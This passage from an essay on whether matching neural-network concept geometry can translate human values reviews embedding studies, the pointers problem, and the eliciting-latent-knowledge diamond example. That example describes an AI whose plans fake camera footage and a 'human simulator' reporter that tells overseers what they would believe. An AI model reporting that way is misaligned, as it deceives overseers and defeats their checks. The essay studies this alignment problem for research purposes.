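D can be large even when the geometric error is small. If the two translations map each new state back to old concepts at most r apart, and utility changes by at most L per unit of distance, then D is at most L × r. D can therefore be large when either r or L is large. A near-symmetry can make r large. For example, reversing the points at 0, 1, 5 and 6.01 changes no distance by more than 0.01, but it moves P to the opposite end of the line.

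L is large when a small difference in meaning makes a large difference in utility. If utility falls by 1 for every degree that a room is too cold, a confusion of 0.1 degrees changes the utility by at most 0.2. Now suppose that "the patient agreed to the operation" has a utility of 10, "the patient refused the operation" has a utility of −100, and the two lie 0.1 apart because the scenes are otherwise identical. L is then at least 1,100, and a translation that confuses the two gets the utility wrong by 110.

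### Do networks keep opposites apart?

A known weakness of networks that learn from context is that they can place antonyms close together. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that "hot" and "cold" both fit naturally into sentences about water, so their vectors end up similar. In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) compared pairs of synonyms with pairs of antonyms and found that their cosine similarities had similar distributions, both in older word vectors and in OpenAI's embeddings.

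The word vectors still contain information that separates opposites. Given the difference between two words' vectors from OpenAI's larger model, a small neural network could tell antonyms from synonyms 85% of the time on words it had not seen in training. Linear classifiers did no better than guessing, but this is weak evidence that the vectors are deficient. A linear rule had little chance because "hot" minus "cold" and "cold" minus "hot" point in opposite directions, yet both are antonym pairs.

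Whole sentences show the same problem. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer to the headline than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close. For example, one encoder gave the paraphrase a cosine of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. By the triangle inequality, swapping the headline with its negation in that encoder would change no distance by more than about 0.35, where the largest possible distance is 2.

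Blair, Procaccia and Tambe ran the clearest test in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), using statements and votes from 11 online deliberations on subjects such as abortion and the minimum wage. They checked whether an encoder placed the statement each participant preferred closer to that participant's own words than the alternative. They then made 875 harder cases in which one statement kept the participant's wording but reversed the opinion, and the other kept the opinion but changed the wording, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

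| Encoder | Correct on real statements | Correct on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |

In real statements, people who agree often use similar words, so an encoder can do fairly well by matching the wording. In one hard case, a statement edited to change "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" had a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original, while a reworded statement of the same opinion scored 0.82. When Blair and colleagues used participants' votes to pick out the few directions that matter for the topic, the edited statement's score fell to −0.74 and the reworded statement's rose to 0.99. The encoder had represented the opinion, but in a small part of the vector that has little influence on distances.

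The encoders learned mainly to find texts on the same subject, and a statement and its denial are on the same subject. A language model that has to answer questions probably separates them better, so these results don't show that every network confuses good with bad. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared human ratings of words on 28 scales with the embeddings of Google's Gemma models. In both the ratings and the embeddings, bad–good was among the scales most closely tied to the main axis of variation. The scales were chosen in advance, so the result doesn't show how much of the whole embedding this axis accounts for.

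Negation also has a fairly consistent direction. According to *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), adding "not" to a concept's name moved its vector in a vision-language model by 31% of the vector's length, and the shifts for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.62. This consistency helps methods that allow only rotations and reflections, because such a map would probably fit badly if it swapped a statement with its denial. A wholesale swap of good and bad is therefore less likely than local errors, which a method that matches items freely could make with almost no increase in distance.

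### From convergence to values

The hope that convergence will help with alignment can be written as an argument with five premises:

1. Separately trained networks, and people, arrange their concepts in similar patterns.
2. These patterns single out one translation, which people can find without labels.
3. The translation pairs each human concept with the machine concept that means the same thing.
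4. It is accurate for the concepts that human values depend on.
5. A machine given the translated goal will act on it as people intended.

If all five hold, people can state a goal in their own terms and have it translated. The forum post *Natural Categories Update* explores an optimistic version. It supposes that if a few words or pictures can convey a concept to someone who already knows it, then the concept also exists in a trained network and can be mapped from one network to another. Explaining such concepts to an AI system would then be much easier.

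The most direct evidence for similar patterns among values comes from Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For each value, they found a direction in a network's activity by subtracting its average activity on text that opposes the value from its average activity on text that follows it. They tabulated the similarities between all 66 directions. The tables from eight combinations of model and training method had an average rank correlation of 0.84.

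The agreement is strong, but the researchers knew which value was which. In the earlier example with points at 0, 1, 4 and 6, a pairing that got every point wrong still scored 0.89. The models also came from only two families, Olmo and Qwen. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world*, Gröger warns that models can still differ significantly in how they represent the world globally, and that this matters for alignment.

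*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* raises the possibility that some of the shared structure exists only because people on Earth produced all the data. This objection matters less for carrying human values than for claims about the structure of reality, because a machine that learned from human data may be the kind whose concepts resemble ours. But the resemblance could fade if later systems learn mainly from their own experiments.

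Online discussions of vec2vec in 2025 raised the question of whether the patterns single out a translation. In *E.G. Blee-Goldman's Shortform*, Blee-Goldman asked what vec2vec implied for the idea that AI systems have fundamentally alien concepts, and asked John Wentworth a related question. The reply was that it counted as evidence for natural abstractions only in a technical sense and was "probably irrelevant", since machine learning papers often don't measure what their authors think they measure. This seems too dismissive of a method that recovers individual passages from unrelated encoders. *Does the Universal Geometry of Embeddings paper have big implications for interpretability* contains a more specific objection, that a passage's vector also carries information such as how often each word occurs, and a method could do well by matching that information without matching meaning. The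 commenter suggests testing metaphorical sentences in different languages, or two mathematical formulations of quantum mechanics that share few symbols.

Another commenter there proposes using round trips to find concepts that one model has and another lacks. This could work for a concept that the second model merges with its neighbours. But, like cycle consistency, it would not reveal that the translation had swapped two concepts.

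So the first two premises are plausible when the networks are similar and the concepts are well separated. The evidence on opposites makes the fourth doubtful for current text encoders, though not necessarily for all networks. The other two premises depend less on geometry.

### What the concepts refer to

Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* explains why it is hard even to say what a correct translation of values would be. People's values depend on latent variables in their own world models, such as whether a stranger is happy. People also care about what these variables actually are, not just their own estimates. For example, someone whose friend is missing wants the friend to actually be well, and believing it wouldn't be enough.

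An AI system that uses the human world model may make bad predictions, but the variables people care about may not be defined in a better model. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a system trying to help that person should do. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, the variables people care about correspond to in the world or in another world model, and to define "correspond".

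Similar geometry only partly answers whether a translation can carry values. A language model trained on human writing will have a concept of ghosts that is close to haunted houses and far from tractors, and a translation may match it perfectly with the human concept. Even a perfect match doesn't determine whether ghosts exist or what to do for someone who cares about them.

Observing people's choices doesn't settle it either. Choices depend on what people expect, so we can't learn from them how people value things they can't affect. Choices can also mislead. Suppose a system shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that went unreported. The system may conclude that people prefer unreported massacres to reported ones.

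The best reply is that many concepts refer to patterns that any good model would capture. Wentworth points out that examining one tree gives information about other trees, so even an alien with a very different world model could have a reason to recognise trees. His later theorems on natural latents make this precise for concepts that meet their conditions. It is much less clear whether "consent" or "dignity" meets them.

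### The translator and the simulator

In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, Paul Christiano describes a translation that nobody can check. He imagines a language model trained on English and Klingon, with no text in both. The model becomes fluent in each language and seems to know enough to translate between them. But if it offers both "great success" and "minor success" as translations of "qapla", a person who knows no Klingon can't tell which to reward. Having two models debate the translation doesn't obviously help, because the evidence is spread thinly over many sentences whose other words are also in dispute.

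Christiano tentatively suggests training a helper model to explain Klingon phrases to a person, and rewarding it when its explanations help the person predict the next word. The person could then use the helper to judge translations. One commenter objected that the helper could reveal the next word, or invent an explanation that happens to lead to it. Christiano says that success depends on favouring the right kind of helper in advance, and that nobody has a credible way to do this.

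*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted videos look good. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, since it predicts the false picture correctly. The goal is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is really there.

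Suppose people label only the cases that they fully understand. Two reporters then fit every label:

- The direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

A translator that reports what the model represents and a simulator that predicts what people would say give the same answers whenever people are right, and differ when a plan fools people. More labels from cases where people are right can't separate the two. If the labels contain human mistakes, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

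Christiano and colleagues looked for other ways to favour the translator. One is to penalise complexity, since the simulator must contain a whole model of human thinking while the translator needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary grows as the predictor's world model becomes larger and stranger, while the model of human thinking stays the same size. They see somewhat more hope in penalising computing time, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, explains in *ELK prize results* that a bad reporter can earn this reward too, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video.

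Matching geometry might make this problem worse. A machine that predicts people well needs concepts for what they believe, so it may have one concept for the diamond being in the vault and another for people believing that it is. The machine's concepts of human beliefs should be arranged much as people arrange their own concepts, including where people are wrong. A method that searches the machine for the closest match to human geometry could therefore select the machine's model of human beliefs and produce the simulator.

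Christiano and colleagues present this as a worst-case argument. They think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would simply learn to translate. They also suggest that people might recognise the right correspondence once they saw it, because everything would make sense, but they want a procedure that would let them know the correspondence was right.

### Similar representations and different behaviour

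We may translate a concept correctly and still not know how a machine will use it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two features of its input, one easy and one hard. It computed both perfectly on new data, yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%. If the two contribute independently, inputs that differ only in the hard feature are about a third as far apart in that layer as inputs that differ only in the easy one.

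Measures such as RSA can therefore be misleading about what a network does. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could look less like one another than like networks trained on easier tasks. This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and partly because there are several ways to compute a hard one. Whether a patient has given valid consent is presumably a hard feature, since it depends on what the patient knew, who else was in the room and what would have happened if the patient had refused.

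Lampinen and colleagues treat a pattern of activity as representing something if one can reliably read that thing from the pattern, and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. The second condition can be used to test a translation. Researchers who think they have found a machine's concept of consent can alter it and see whether the machine's decisions change as they should. *The Concept of Representation in ML* supports such tests on philosophical grounds, because what a representation is about depends partly on its function.

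Liu and colleagues measured how well the geometry of values predicts behaviour. They trained models to follow one value at a time and recorded how this changed their adherence to others, using about 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflict. Geometric similarities between values predicted these changes with a rank correlation of at most 0.45 on average. Any symmetric measure could reach at most 0.89 on average, because training on honesty may affect kindness differently than training on kindness affects honesty. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05.

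A value's position relative to other values predicts its effects much better than its description does, but most of the effects remain unpredicted. An agent with an explicit utility function would avoid this difficulty, but current language models acquire their values through training, and a well-translated goal could still have side effects on their other values.

### Averaging, caution and asking

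When several translations fit, an agent can average their utilities, choose the option with the best worst case, or ask someone for a label. Return to the line with points at 0, 1, 5 and 6, and suppose that P is worth 10, the middle points are worth 0, and the agent doesn't know which end of the copy is P. The results depend on the utility of S, the other end:

| Utility of S | Averaging | Best worst case | Asking which end is P |
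|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | goes to an end, 5 on average | no preference, since every point could be worth 0 | 10 |
| −5 | goes to an end, 2.5 on average | stays in the middle, 0 | 10 |
| −20 | stays in the middle, 0 | stays in the middle, 0 | 10 |

Averaging over translations partly accounts for the stakes, but it needs a probability for each translation. Equal probabilities make sense when an exact symmetry makes the translations fit equally well. If some fit better than others, nobody has a good rule for converting fit into the probability that a translation is correct, and a wrong translation can fit better than the right one.

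Choosing cautiously requires a list of plausible translations, but not their probabilities. An absurd translation can make every option look terrible if the list is too long, while a list that is too short may leave out the right translation. Choosing cautiously also gives up a lot when the possible loss is small, as in the second row.

Asking for a label is often the easiest solution. In the earlier example of ten clusters of five indistinguishable concepts, identifying every concept took 40 labels, but a goal that depends only on fire engines needs one. The 2D bound also shows when asking isn't worthwhile. If the right utility function is among the candidates, and no two candidates differ by more than D on any option, then a label can't improve the agent's result by more than 2D in utility.

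An agent needs a translator that reports uncertainty in its translations to ask good questions. Christiano wants a translator that could indicate that a Klingon word refers to a small animal, probably something like a frog. Most methods for unpaired translation return a single map without indicating whether another fits equally well.

Labels can also introduce new errors. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, used encoders to find arguments for or against a claim. With the best encoder, 39.7% of the results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Training on labelled examples reduced this to 2%. On another set of arguments, however, it raised the share of results that took the requested side but were about the wrong claim from 5.6% to 12.9%. More varied training examples reduced this second error for encoders that were powerful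 enough.

Asking people fails altogether when they can't recognise the right answer, as with the diamond. Suppose one plan protects the diamond 40% of the time and fails visibly otherwise, while a second lets a thief take it and fakes the video. The direct translator rates the plans 0.4 and 0, and the human simulator rates them 0.4 and 1. Averaging gives 0.4 and 0.5, so the agent chooses the second plan. A person judging the videos would also prefer the second plan. A cautious agent chooses the first plan, because its worst case is 0.4 instead of 0, but only if somebody has already found the direct translator and included it among the candidates.
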